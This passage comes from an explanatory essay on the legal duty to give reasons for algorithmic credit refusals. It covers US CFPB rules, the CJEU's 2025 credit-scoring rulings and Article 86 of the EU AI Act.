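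Letting a panel choose the reasons instead of the lender does not remove the problem. Lai and colleagues warn that the choice of whose judgments to use can introduce biases, and that designers must test and justify that choice for each use. A majority vote may be good enough for film reviews, but in lending it could discard a reason that matters to only a few people. For example, a recent immigrant who is refused a loan may have a long credit record abroad that the lender never saw. She could challenge the refusal if she knew that her credit history had counted against her, but a panel of lifelong residents might not think that reason worth mentioning.

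A lender has less freedom to pick the reasons that suit it when it follows a fixed, published rule, such as the comparison with average scores that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts. A regulator with access to the model could repeat the calculation and see whether the lender had left anything out.

### What the law requires

#### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A letter limited to changeable reasons is therefore adequate only if those are the principal ones. The second applicant's letter would be inadequate because it omits the largest reason. For the first applicant, the four largest contributions came from debt, income, enquiries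 and the browser, so a lender that disclosed four reasons would have to include the browser.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on how the duty to give reasons applies to decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). This did not repeal the duty, which comes from the underlying law and regulation. The bureau regards guidance as generally non-binding and as creating no substantive rights, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, explains how they can still use withdrawn CFPB guidance in court.

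#### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The leading case in the European Union began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

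The ruling requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A company cannot decide on its own to leave out information it considers a trade secret. It has to inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

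The requirement that explanations be concise allows some selection of reasons. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) even suggests that it could be enough to tell someone the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But personal data includes facts a person cannot change. If the second applicant's letter came from a European lender, it would probably be inadequate, because she could not challenge the use of her credit history without knowing it had been used.

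#### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the person thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation of the AI's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the decision using the AI's output, whereas the GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means.

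It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from August 2, 2026, with listed exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so on a plain reading it already applies. But for systems such as credit scoring, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2, 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that are not yet in place, and that passage does not mention the right to an explanation.

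Whenever the right takes effect, listing only the changeable reasons would probably not satisfy it if an unchangeable reason weighed most, because that reason is surely a main element of the decision. Even a complete list of features would not be enough, because it would not describe the AI's role, such as whether an employee reviewed the score and could overrule it.

A lender could give useful advice and still come close to meeting all three duties by listing the main reasons and marking the ones the applicant can change. The second applicant's letter would list her short credit history, her debts and her enquiries, in that order. It would then state that she would have been approved with a debt ratio of 40%, and explain the model's role in the decision.
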